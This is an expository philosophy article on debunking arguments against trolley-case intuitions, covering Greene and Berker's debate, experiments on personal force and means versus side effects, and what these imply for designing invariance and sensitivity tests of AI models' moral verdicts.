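# Debunking arguments against intuitions that a feature is morally relevant

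## Moral intuitions, debunking arguments and invariance tests

A debunking argument is an argument that a judgment deserves less trust because of what causes people to make it. In moral philosophy, the target is usually a judgment about a particular case. People condemn an act in one situation but allow it in another that differs in some feature, such as whether the killer touches the victim, and the debunker replies that this feature affects their verdicts without being a reason for them. Philosophers and psychologists have debated these arguments since the early 2000s, mostly using a few imaginary cases about runaway trolleys. The dispute has recently become practical too, because people who write tests for AI systems have to decide which features of a case should not change a system's moral verdict.

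### The switch and footbridge cases

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made the trolley cases famous. In each, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by doing something that kills one other person. In the switch case, they can hit a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, they can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off a bridge above the track, so that his body stops the trolley.

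Most people approve of hitting the switch, and far fewer approve of the push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put the cases to 70,000 visitors to a website and found this order in every country, with national averages of 81 per cent for the switch and 51 per cent for the push. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Older accounts report that people generally reject the push, which is not quite true of this sample, but the debunker wants to explain the gap between the cases, and that gap remains.

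Small changes of wording can matter to philosophers even in the switch case. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the best-known brain-imaging studies make the respondent the trolley's driver, whereas much of the philosophical discussion concerns a bystander near a switch. Thomson came to believe that the driver may turn the trolley but the bystander may not. The term "the switch case" usually covers both versions, and most psychological studies don't distinguish them.

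A larger difficulty is that the switch and footbridge cases differ in at least two ways. The man on the bridge dies as a means to saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect. The push also involves personal force, meaning force on the victim that comes directly from the agent's own muscles. Thomson's loop case partly separates these two differences. In it, the side track bends back to join the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. The one seems to die as a means, but nobody is pushed. Awad and colleagues found that approval for turning the trolley is somewhat lower in the loop case than in the switch case, but still well above approval for the push.

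### Deontological and consequentialist judgments

Philosophers call a moral theory consequentialist if it makes the value of an act depend only on its consequences, and deontological if it recognises rights and duties that can forbid an act even when it would have the best results. Psychologists also apply these terms to individual judgments. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the psychologist Joshua Greene calls a judgment consequentialist if it favours a characteristically consequentialist conclusion (better to save more lives), and deontological if it favours a characteristically deontological one (wrong despite the benefits).

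Greene labels a judgment by the kind of principle that most easily supports it, whoever makes the judgment. Thomson, whom he cites as a deontologist, once said that one may turn the trolley, and Greene counts that verdict as consequentialist because the simplest consequentialist principle supports it. The verdict that doctors may not take an unwilling donor's organs to save five patients counts as deontological because the many consequentialists who share it need a good deal of extra explanation to justify it. Greene defined the words this loosely so that he could test his hypothesis. If a deontological judgment had to be made out of respect for a rule, no emotional reaction could be a deontological judgment, and the hypothesis would be false by definition.

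Berker notes that the two definitions do not match. Greene identifies consequentialist judgments by the principle that would most easily support them, and deontological judgments by the verdict that typically sets the rival theories apart. Nearly all deontologists approve of turning the trolley when they imagine themselves as the driver, yet under these definitions their approval counts as consequentialist, not deontological. Simpler definitions are enough for the experiments. A deontological judgment forbids an act even though it would bring the better outcome, while a consequentialist judgment, which many psychologists call utilitarian, favors whatever brings the better outcome. Both labels apply regardless of how the person reached the verdict.

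### Intuitions, and two ways to survey them

People who condemn the push usually do so at once, and many cannot say why. Their verdict is an intuition, a moral judgment that seems right to someone who has not inferred it from other judgments. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund, in a definition that *Hand over Heart Primes Moral Judgments and Behavior* quotes, describe a moral intuition as an evaluative feeling that comes without any awareness of searching, weighing or inferring. Berker warns that philosophers do not mean just any gut feeling by the term. Philosophers also disagree about whether an intuition is a judgment or an experience that prompts one, as seeing a red patch prompts the belief that something is red. Surveys record judgments in either case, so the dispute makes little difference to the evidence.

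A case judgment is an intuition about one described situation, such as that pushing the man is wrong. A researcher can't tell from one case judgment which features of the situation produced it. To find out, the researcher has to compare people's verdicts on two cases that differ in one feature. A difference between the verdicts is called case sensitivity. The researcher can also ask people directly, without presenting cases, whether it matters morally that a killer used his own hands. Their answer is the feature's stated relevance.

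These measures can give different results. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) studied three principles that seem to guide people's verdicts: harmful action is worse than harmful omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. They asked whether people cite these principles when explaining their verdicts, and concluded that conscious reasoning has access to some of them but not others. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits as a side effect a harm that it forbids as a means. The verdicts of their large web sample fitted the principle, but most respondents gave no justification that could account for their verdicts. Asking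 people directly whether a feature matters could show a smaller gap than asking them for a justification, because someone who could never have formulated the double-effect principle may well agree with it on hearing it.

Sometimes it is clear, without asking people directly, that their verdicts depend on a feature they don't consider morally important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. People preferred the certain option three to one. When other participants read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people sure to die under the certain option, the preferences were almost exactly reversed. The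 choice of words made a very large difference to the verdicts, though hardly anyone would defend it as morally important. Conversely, people may insist that a feature matters and then give the same verdict with or without it.

### Debunking and undercutting

Greene borrows a clear everyday example of debunking from a 1977 report by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They set out several identical pairs of pantyhose in a row and asked people to choose. People tended to prefer whatever was on the right, but they explained their choices by the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity.

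A shopper might believe that the pair of stockings she chose is the best in the row. If psychologists tell her that she chose it for its position, she loses her reason for the belief, since she would have thought as highly of any other pair in that place. Philosophers call this undercutting, which means removing the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If the psychologists add that all the pairs were identical, they show that her belief is false. They can do this because they chose the stockings. A moral debunker has no such access to the moral facts and can only tell people where their verdicts come from.

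Undercutting the verdict that pushing is wrong therefore does not show that pushing is permissible. The verdict may have other support. If it has none, we should doubt it, but accepting the consequentialist verdict requires a further argument.

The stocking example also depends on the obvious, unstated assumption that a pair's place in the row has nothing to do with its quality. If the shop always put its best pair on the right, the shopper could learn that she chooses by position and still reasonably keep her belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers compare unreliable moral judgments to faulty scientific instruments. This comparison needs a similar assumption, because one can call a thermometer faulty only if one knows what it ought to respond to. In moral cases, the assumption would be that pushing someone by hand has nothing to do with the wrongness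 of killing him. That is far from obvious, and people disagree about it.

### Invariance tests

An invariance test for an AI system relies on the claim that some feature is morally irrelevant, because it fails a model whose verdict changes when only that feature changes. In one version of the footbridge case, the agent pushes a stranger off the bridge with his hands. In another, he stands in the same place and presses a button that opens a trapdoor under the stranger's feet. The same man falls and the same five people live in both versions, which differ only in whether the agent uses personal force. The tester asks the model about each version separately. The model fails if it forbids the push but allows the trapdoor, and passes if it allows both or forbids both.

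The tester never needs to know whether it is permissible to kill the man, which is the method's great attraction. If the right verdicts on the two cases *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same, whatever they are (*y*₁ = *y*₂), but the model's verdicts differ (*f*(*x*₁) ≠ *f*(*x*₂)), the model must be wrong about at least one case. The test doesn't show which one.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose tests of this kind for models whose answers people cannot verify, either because the model is better at the task than they are or because nobody knows the right answers. As an example of the first case, they test Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far above human level and estimates each side's chances in a given position. When a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board cannot affect who is winning. Yet they found positions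 where rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate by as much as 69 per cent. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong, without knowing the right one.

Passing an invariance test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Fluri and colleagues note that finding no inconsistency does not mean that there are no errors. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, add that a model that gave the same answer to everything would look perfectly invariant. Testers therefore also need sensitivity tests, which a model fails if its verdict does not change when a relevant feature does. For example, a model that forbids pushing the stranger to save five lives should still permit pushing him gently out of the way of a falling beam.

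*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest relative of the sensitivity test in the software literature, the "directional expectation test", in which the tester changes an input and expects the answer to change in a particular way. One of its examples also shows that the tester has to know the program's task before deciding which changes are irrelevant. If a program has to decide whether an airline passenger's message is positive or negative, replacing one place name with another should make no difference, though Google's commercial system changed its answer in 20.8 per cent of such trials. But if a program has to decide whether two questions about the population of England are duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them changes the right answer.

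The rules of chess guarantee that a rotated position is worth the same as the original. No such rules guarantee that personal force is morally irrelevant, so someone designing a moral test could label a relevant feature irrelevant, or the reverse.

A test designer may call a feature irrelevant when it matters. This happens even in ordinary language tasks. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites a study in which a significant share of the supposedly harmless changes to a text altered the right answer or left human raters in disagreement about it. If personal force does make a killing worse, a model that forbids the push and allows the trapdoor may be right both times. The invariance test then penalises the model for responding to a morally relevant feature, and a developer who trains the model to pass will train the distinction out of it.

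The opposite mistake is to call a feature relevant when it does not matter. Suppose people in some country judge a killing less harshly when the victim is a foreigner, and would defend the distinction if asked. A test author who defers to them will write no invariance test for nationality, and a model that has picked up the prejudice from human writing will keep it. If the author also writes a sensitivity test for nationality, models will fail it for lacking the prejudice.

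An author who labels more features irrelevant catches more prejudices but also penalises more sound distinctions, so caution does not favour either side. A survey may well show that people treat personal force as relevant, in their verdicts on cases, in what they say when asked directly, or in both, but a debunking argument calls those very judgments into question. That leaves the question of when the author of the test may overrule surveyed people who treat a feature as relevant.

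## The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have used Greene's dual-process theory to try to debunk deontological intuitions as a class. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives consequentialist ones. They conclude that people should distrust their deontological intuitions about cases, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, but can go on trusting their consequentialist ones. The theory only describes how people reach their verdicts, so the conclusion needs at least one further premise about which verdicts deserve trust. Berker finds several candidates that Greene and Singer's writings either contain or could easily suggest to a reader, and thinks that only one deserves a serious answer.

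### Two arguments that fail

The crudest argument is that only consequentialist intuitions carry any weight, because they involve abstract reasoning while emotion drives deontological intuitions. Berker labels this "Emotions Bad, Reasoning Good". It includes no reason to think that emotions mislead people about morality, and philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have argued that emotions help people see what matters. Someone who is horrified to see a man beat a child has probably understood the situation better than someone who feels nothing. The defenders of emotion could be wrong, but a debunker would have to show it. Berker adds that consequentialist answers to cases like the footbridge were correlated with activity in one brain region associated with emotion, so a general suspicion of emotion would apply to consequentialist intuitions too.

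The argument from heuristics at least gives a reason to distrust deontological intuitions. A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that uses little information. The debunker argues that emotional responses outside morality tend to rely on heuristics and so tend to be unreliable, and infers that the emotional responses behind deontological intuitions are unreliable in the same way. Berker's main objection is that psychologists usually call something a heuristic when they have a good idea of the right answers. Kahneman and Tversky could show that people misjudge probabilities because anyone can work out the correct probability. But there is no agreed answer to the footbridge case, so a debunker who calls people's horror at the push an unreliable heuristic is claiming to know the right moral answer.

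He has smaller complaints too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that quick rules often do better than slow deliberation. People who judge an act by its consequences surely do not work out every consequence, so they probably take shortcuts as well. And a heuristic need not be unreliable at all. The philosopher Frances Kamm reminded Berker of the rule that a whole number is divisible by three if the sum of its digits is, which is quick and never fails. (He rejects an argument from evolutionary history as well, since evolution presumably shaped consequentialist intuitions too.)

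A debunker who can show that some feature is irrelevant can catch an error without knowing the right answers, as Fluri and colleagues did with the chess program. The argument that Berker takes seriously relies on a premise that some feature is irrelevant.

### The premises and their support

Berker calls it the argument from morally irrelevant factors. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- P1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to the features that make a dilemma personal.
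- P2. The features that make a dilemma personal are morally irrelevant.
- C1. So the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to morally irrelevant features.
- C2. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

"Personal" is a technical term from Greene's early brain-imaging studies. A dilemma counts as personal if the proposed act is likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm does not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. Pushing the man off the footbridge meets this definition, but turning the trolley does not, because it deflects a threat that the five already faced. Greene called the definition a first attempt and has since abandoned it, mostly in favor of personal force.

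P1 is an empirical claim that only experiments can support. They would have to show that people's deontological verdicts depend on these features and that emotional processing is responsible.

P2 is the irrelevance premise, a moral claim that no experiment could establish. Greene and Singer both admit that they rely on a moral intuition here. Singer holds that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed by a method available a million years ago or by one invented two centuries ago. Berker counts the admission in the argument's favour, because a debunker who openly adds a moral premise avoids the common objection that one cannot derive a conclusion about how we ought to judge from facts about how we do judge.

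C1 follows from the two premises, but C2 does not follow from C1. Neither premise is about consequentialist intuitions, so the words "unlike consequentialist ones" need separate support. The claim that deontological intuitions have no force is also too strong. A teacher who gives slightly higher marks for neat handwriting is responding to something irrelevant, but her marks may still depend mostly on the quality of the essays. Her pupils should trust the marks a little less, but not ignore them. To reach C2, the debunker would have to show that deontological intuitions depend mostly or entirely on the irrelevant features.

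### The jury example

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, Greene (2010) accepted this as a fair formulation overall but wanted a weaker conclusion. He claimed only that the findings cast doubt on the reliability of deontological judgments without casting the same doubt on consequentialist ones.

To show how science can contribute to a moral conclusion, he begins with juries in death-penalty cases. Researchers have found that the defendant's race affects these juries' decisions. The finding alone does not show that any decision is unfair. Combined with the moral claim that juries ought to treat a defendant's race as irrelevant, it supports the conclusion that at least some of the decisions are unfair. No study of juries could prove the moral claim, but almost everyone already accepted it and needed the research only to learn that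 race affects the decisions.

Greene then makes an argument with the same structure about trolley cases. The factual premise is that people's verdicts depend strongly on whether an act involves personal force. In his experiments, about twice as many people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him. The moral premise is that personal force is irrelevant to whether such acts are acceptable. He concludes that people's judgments in trolley cases are "at least somewhat unreliable".

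This conclusion is much weaker than C2. It concerns judgments about trolley cases, both deontological and consequentialist, and somewhat unreliable judgments may still deserve some weight. It also leaves open which verdicts are mistaken, as in the jury example. If juries treat black and white defendants differently in otherwise similar cases, that alone does not show whether they are too harsh towards one group or too lenient towards the other.

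Greene credits the philosopher T. M. Scanlon with the objection that, unlike what Greene hopes to do, the jury argument does not change anyone's values. Nearly everyone who hears it already opposes racism, and the research only shows them where it occurs. Greene has the more ambitious aim of using psychology to help decide what people should value. He replies that the finding would certainly challenge anyone convinced that the upstanding jurors of his state could never decide a case unjustly. This reply is weak, because that person would mainly have to give up a belief about jurors rather than a value.

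Greene's other reply, an example about incest, is better. A half-brother and half-sister meet as adults and fall in love, and both have had operations that make children extremely unlikely. Suppose that people find incest repellent because the aversion protected their ancestors' children from genetic disease. If that ancestral danger is morally irrelevant to an act that is harmless now, and this relationship is harmless, then the revulsion is a response to something morally irrelevant. Here the factual premise does cast doubt on a value, because many people who feel the revulsion think the couple are doing wrong.

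Greene concludes only that we have no reason to think the incestuous relationship wrong if it is on the whole harmless and nobody can justify condemning it without relying on intuition. Because his argument is an undercutting one, some independent justification could survive it. In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott examines a later version of Greene's case for the relevance of science, which again uses incest as its example. He denies that Greene has found any way to get from cognitive science to ethics.

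### Two narrower versions

C2 covers all deontological intuitions, but Greene's experiments mostly concerned cases in which someone kills or injures another person. Paulo (2018, *In Search of Greene's Argument*) calls the argument in Berker's form "far too wide in scope". Dale and Gawronski (2022, *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*) give examples from Richard Dean. People judge that they should keep their promises and should not shoplift, and some judge that they should pray at set times. None of these judgments is about bodily harm, so a theory of how people react to bodily harm may be irrelevant to them. Dale and Gawronski conclude that P1 is false unless new data support it. "Unsupported" would be more accurate, because trolley experiments cannot show what drives such judgments.

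Paulo reconstructs three arguments from Greene's work. He accepts what he calls the Personalness Argument, which concludes that empirical research can advance ethics, and a Combined Argument against deontology, but he considers the third, the Indirect Route, invalid. He does not think that either argument he accepts casts doubt on deontology as philosophers have traditionally understood it. Greene uses the word "deontological" loosely, so an argument against the verdicts he labels this way can succeed without undermining a theory about rights and duties.

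Dale and Gawronski adapt from Paulo an argument that applies only to trolley cases but still singles out the deontological judgments. In outline:

1. In cases like the switch, people tend to make consequentialist judgments.
2. In cases like the footbridge, they tend to make deontological judgments.
3. Cases like the footbridge have a high level of personal involvement.
4. Cases like the switch have a low level.
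5. The level of personal involvement strongly influences people's judgments in trolley cases.
6. The level of personal involvement is morally irrelevant.
7. So the level of personal involvement strongly influences people's judgments in cases like the footbridge.
8. So a morally irrelevant factor strongly influences people's deontological judgments in trolley cases, which are therefore at least somewhat unreliable.

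Dale and Gawronski object to the move from steps 1–6 to step 7. If verdicts change with the level of personal involvement, the distortion may come from the high level in the footbridge case or from the low level in the switch case. For example, people who think about pushing the man might fully grasp what it is to kill him, while people who think about using a switch might lose sight of it. Steps 1–6 could then all be true, and the mistaken verdict would be the approval of using the switch. In a 2014 article, Greene also asked whether people are oversensitive to personal involvement in the footbridge case or undersensitive to it in the switch case.

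A defender might answer that involvement influences people in both cases, since they would judge either case differently if the level of involvement changed. Step 7 would then be easy to accept. But by the same reasoning, an irrelevant factor influences the consequentialist verdict on the switch, so the argument would count equally against both kinds of judgment. Dale and Gawronski reject the answer on the similar ground that it does not show which level of involvement is morally better.

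Their other version is Greene's own 2010 argument about trolley judgments in general. They consider it valid and sound, but uninformative, because it shows only that something is going wrong somewhere. It is valid partly because they define "reliable" in a note as something like "unaffected by morally irrelevant factors". On that definition, someone who calls the judgments somewhat unreliable is only repeating that an irrelevant factor affects them, not saying how often they are wrong.

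According to Dale and Gawronski, Greene needs a broader argument to show that deontological judgments are the ones at fault. He argues that people should not rely on automatic emotional responses to problems for which evolution, culture and experience have not prepared them, and that trolley cases are such problems. Dale and Gawronski reject this argument because it depends on the dual-process theory, which they think the evidence contradicts.

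The general version is more useful for writing invariance tests than for refuting deontology because, like an invariance test, it leaves open which verdict is wrong. The argument does not support its premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, though. Someone who takes the surveyed verdicts as evidence that personal force matters will reject that premise. He would already expect personal force to influence those verdicts, so finding that it does gives him no reason to change his mind.

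### Whether the science does any work

Berker has four worries about the argument from morally irrelevant factors. First, P1 may be false because the personal dilemmas are not the ones that people judge deontologically. Second, P2 may look implausible once someone has found the features that do prompt these judgments. Third, C2 would not follow even from true premises, because consequentialist intuitions may have comparable faults. His fourth and most pressing worry is that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument.

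He tests this by removing the scientific claims. The argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional" in P1 and C1, and it remains so even if a single mental faculty produces both kinds of verdict. It depends only on which features people's verdicts respond to and whether those features are morally relevant. A debunker can therefore either rely on a moral intuition about relevance, which makes the brain findings unnecessary, or insist on using the brain findings and return to one of the bad arguments from emotion, heuristics or evolution.

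Berker also imagines the best case for neuroscience, in which researchers find that a part of the brain active whenever people make some gross error in logic is also active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. He would not abandon the intuition for that reason. If the intuition were that killing infants is wrong, nobody would start killing infants, and it would be sensible to wait for research that could distinguish the two kinds of brain activity. If people looked again and saw that the intuition rested on the same confusion as the logical error, they should give it up, but because of the confusion, which they could now recognise without a scanner. Berker compares the scan to a friend's suggestion that a mathematician try using a particular theorem. The suggestion may lead her to a proof, but the proof does not depend on the suggestion.

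Greene thinks that Berker conflates the claim that the argument depends on a moral judgment science cannot supply, which is true, with the claim that science contributes nothing to the argument, which does not follow. The finding about race is not enough to show that juries decide unfairly, but it is necessary, because someone who knew only that race ought to be irrelevant would have no grounds for accusing any jury of unfairness. Greene makes the same point about personal force. Berker had accused him of deciding without empirical evidence that personal dilemmas are the ones that prompt deontological judgments, and Greene replies that his experiments tested which features change people's verdicts.

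This is a good defence of psychology, because P1 is an empirical claim and Berker grants that it would count against deontological intuitions if irrelevant features did prompt them. It does not defend neuroscience, which was Berker's target. The jury argument requires only a record of what juries decided, and the argument about personal force requires only people's answers to questions about cases, so neither uses evidence about the brain.

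Greene concedes most of this. He writes that his argument is not essentially about neuroscience, and that brain data matter because they support the dual-process theory, which has other evidence as well. But he thinks the theory also explains why nobody could turn the same argument against consequentialist judgments. Consequentialist thinking in a trolley case consists of counting lives, so it cannot make the verdict depend on whether someone is pushed if the number of lives stays the same.

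This is clear without any theory of the mind, since pushing makes no difference under a rule based only on the number of lives, whatever part of the brain applies it. The theory is more useful for the factual question of whether people who approve of using the switch are actually applying such a rule. They might approve only because killing with a switch does not upset them. Psychologists could gather evidence on this in several ways, possibly including brain scans.

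Other philosophers are similarly divided over the role of neuroscience. In the two arguments he accepts, Paulo finds no specific role for neuroscience, by which he means work with brain scanners and similar equipment, not questionnaires. Liao (2017), in *Neuroscience and ethics*, argues that neuroscientific evidence can contribute to ethics as part of a debunking argument, but that Greene's own argument fails to undermine deontological judgments.

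Berker and Greene mostly agree about the irrelevance premise. Greene says nearly everyone agrees that personal force does not matter in itself, and Berker says no reasonable philosopher will think it matters whether someone does harm with his bare hands or from a distance. But Berker expects deontologists to deny that their judgments rest on so crude a distinction. If people condemn pushing the man for some other reason, such as that it uses his body to stop the trolley, then the argument targets the wrong feature, even if Greene is right about personal force. Experiments can test whether pushing itself changes people's verdicts.

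## Does pushing change moral judgments? The experiments

The footbridge case combines several features. The agent stands beside the man, touches him, moves him with his own strength and uses the man's body to stop the trolley. A debunker who claims that people respond to one of these features has to vary it while holding the others fixed. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) did this for distance, touch and personal force.

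### Four ways off the bridge

The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, paid them three dollars each and gave each person a single dilemma with a diagram. In the four footbridge versions, a workman with a heavy backpack stands on a bridge above the track, and a bystander named Joe can save five other workmen from a trolley only by getting the first workman onto the rails. Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself, and there is no time to take the backpack off the workman. The versions differ in how the workman leaves the bridge.

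| What Joe does | Stands near him | Touches him | Uses personal force | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Respondents answered yes or no to whether Joe's act was morally acceptable, and then rated it on a nine-point scale. The article analyses the ratings. Greene published the percentages later, in his book *Moral Tribes*.

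Each row of the table differs from the next in one respect. Joe pushes the workman with his own strength in both the hands and pole versions, so those differ only in whether he touches him, and the difference in their ratings could be due to chance. The near and distant switches differ only in where Joe stands, and their ratings were almost the same. In the pole and near switch versions, Joe stands beside the workman without touching him, but he uses his own strength to move him only in the pole version. Those ratings differed by 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small to medium effect.

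Cushman and colleagues reported in 2006 that people judge harm more severely when it involves physical contact. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force explained this result, since people who touch a victim in these stories usually push him as well. Their own test of touch compared groups of 154 and 72 people, so it could have missed a small effect.

Each respondent saw only one version, so the experiment measured case sensitivity by comparing different people's judgments. This is a strength, because people who see both the pole and the trapdoor cases may adjust one verdict to match the other. But it also means that the study did not observe any individual judging the two cases differently.

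The researchers repeated the comparison online with 91 volunteers and a different story. Five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can save them only if it sheds a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory, respondents gave an average of 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger by hand, 2.33 when he used an oar and 3.30 when he accelerated so that the passenger tumbled off the back. The pattern matched the footbridge results, but the effect of personal force was larger (0.69 standard deviations). Even when the agent accelerated, the average rating was below "permissible".

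### When the death is a side effect

In all these stories the victim's removal is the agent's means of saving the five. To find out whether personal force also matters when the death is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 people one of four further trolley cases. Two involved no personal force. In one, Thomson's loop case, the body of the man on the side track stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, and his death contributes nothing.

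In the other two cases, Joe has to cross a high, narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will turn the trolley, and a workman is standing in his way. In one version, Joe runs across and knocks the workman off as he goes. In the other, Joe has to push him aside to get past. Joe uses his own force on the workman in both versions, but harming him is a separate step in the plan only in the second.

The push was less acceptable than each of the other three acts, and those three did not differ reliably from one another. The collision is the striking case. Joe hits a man with his own body and sends him to his death, and respondents found this about as acceptable as turning a trolley by switch. Personal force seems to have counted only when Joe used it on purpose against the victim. (The article also reports no overall effect of personal force in this experiment, but the two statistics it prints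 for that test contradict each other, so the comparisons between individual cases are a better guide.)

A reanalysis of 19 dilemmas from the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues gave a similar result. On the seven-point scale, harm as a means had an average rating of 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it. Harm as a side effect averaged 4.53 with personal force and 4.25 without it, a difference in the opposite direction that may well be due to chance. Only three of the dilemmas combined personal force with harm as a means. Unlike the first result, in which the loop case and its variant with the weight were rated equally, this one showed harm as a means rated worse than harm as a side effect even without personal force.

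As a proposal for further research, Greene and colleagues suggest that a part of the mind that plans physical movements might explain the combination. It would track what a person's muscles are about to do to an object, and for what purpose, and people would judge it wrong to carry out any plan to harm somebody directly in this way.

Pushing the workman out of the way scored about 5 out of 9, roughly the same as dropping him through a trapdoor to stop the trolley. If personal force combined with intention fully explained the verdicts, the push should have scored lower. The researchers offer two guesses, neither of which they tested. Dropping a man onto the tracks may lower the trapdoor's rating because it is a further deliberate harm, and pushing a man aside may be rated higher because it does not use him.

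Their classification of the cases is also questionable. Joe needs to push the workman aside but does not need him to fall. One could even say that someone who pushes the man in the original footbridge case intends only to put a heavy body in front of the trolley and foresees the death as a side effect. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say psychology needs a theory of how people divide an act into what the agent intends and what merely results.

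### The replication in 45 countries

New Yorkers and Bostonians might be unusual. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The 140 participating laboratories translated the materials into local languages. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so that they could not choose an analysis based on its results. Each respondent judged a trolley case and then a speedboat case of the same type. The analysis grouped countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, following an earlier survey of moral preferences.

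The main analysis excluded 80.6 per cent of the people who had finished the survey. The team dropped people who failed checks on whether they had read the story, answered carelessly, found the material confusing, had technical trouble or were not native speakers of the survey's language. They also dropped anyone who already knew dilemmas of this kind, a group that made up 52.7 per cent of the sample.

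To test the effect of personal force, the researchers compared the pole with the switch beside the workman. They claimed an effect only if the Bayes factor was above 10, meaning the data were more than 10 times as likely if there was an effect than if there was none. The factor for personal force exceeded 10 in all three clusters, ranging from 80 in the West to over 24 million in the South. The factor for the interaction between personal force and harm as a means exceeded 10 only in the West.

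| Cluster | People in the test of personal force | Loss of approval from personal force, in points out of 9 | The same in standard deviations | People in the test of the interaction | Bayes factor for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 381 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 323 | 0.6 |
| Southern | 622 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 690 | 9.4 |
| Western | 566 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2,971 | Over 100 billion |

The effect of personal force also held under every change to the exclusion rules. It appeared in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat stories, when Bago and colleagues readmitted people who knew trolley problems and when they excluded nobody. So although the exclusions look alarming, they do not seem to have produced the main result. Like the original study, the replication found no evidence that touch matters in addition to force.

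The evidence for the interaction is weaker. "Inconclusive" means that the data did not settle the question, and the team had estimated that each cluster would need 1,800 people, far more than it obtained in the East or the South. When the team readmitted people who already knew such dilemmas, the evidence for the interaction in the trolley cases became strong in the South, and with no exclusions at all it became strong in the East too. In the speedboat story, the evidence stayed inconclusive in both clusters under every exclusion rule. The article is inconsistent about the South, calling the interaction inconclusive in its summary and replicated in its conclusion, and the summary is the safer reading.

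The interaction also calls for caution, even in the West, because the replication kept the loop case and the collision but replaced the other two cases with the ordinary switch and the ordinary footbridge. Bago and colleagues regard the substitutes as structurally equivalent. But the footbridge differs from the loop case in more than personal force, because Joe throws a man into danger instead of redirecting a trolley that is already rolling. That difference could account for part of the measured interaction. The original pair on the narrow bridge, a collision and a push, was better matched. The test of personal force itself avoids this problem, because the same man falls from the same bridge in both the pole case and the near-switch case.

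The word "universal" also needs qualifying, because the respondents were mostly young (26 on average) and educated, and had internet access. Bago and colleagues did not survey small hunter-gatherer societies, and they limit their claim to the cultures they tested. They predicted stronger effects in more collectivist countries, where they expected guilt and shame to weigh more heavily, but found no good evidence for this in their registered analysis.

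### Means and side effects without the push

A deontologist can accept that pushing changes people's verdicts and still hope that those verdicts depend mostly on a more respectable distinction, between harming someone as a means and harming him as a side effect. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies of that distinction, with 24,058 participants. People judged harm as a means more severely. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in studies that showed the two kinds of case to separate groups, and 0.57, on a slightly different measure, in studies that showed both to the same people.

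The gap between judgments of harm as a means and harm as a side effect was much smaller when the agent did not make physical contact with the victim. In studies with separate groups, it was 0.99 with contact and 0.41 without. In studies where the same people judged both kinds of case, it was 0.71 and 0.24. Studies that asked whether an act was permissible showed the same pattern. Without contact, the odds of approval were about twice as high for a side effect as for a means. The article gives a ratio of 19.48 with contact, but its margin of error implies a value between about 4.5 and 12, so 19.48 is probably a misprint.

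Feltz and May conclude that contact largely controls the size of the effect, but their data do not quite establish an interaction between contact and the means/side-effect distinction. They counted a study as involving contact if the agent touched the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case, as with the footbridge and the switch. These studies would also show a bigger gap if contact made any killing look worse by a fixed amount, whether the death was a means or a side effect. An experiment that varies force and intention separately, like the one on the narrow bridge, is needed to tell these possibilities apart. The meta-analysis also used a broad category of contact, so it cannot separate touch from force.

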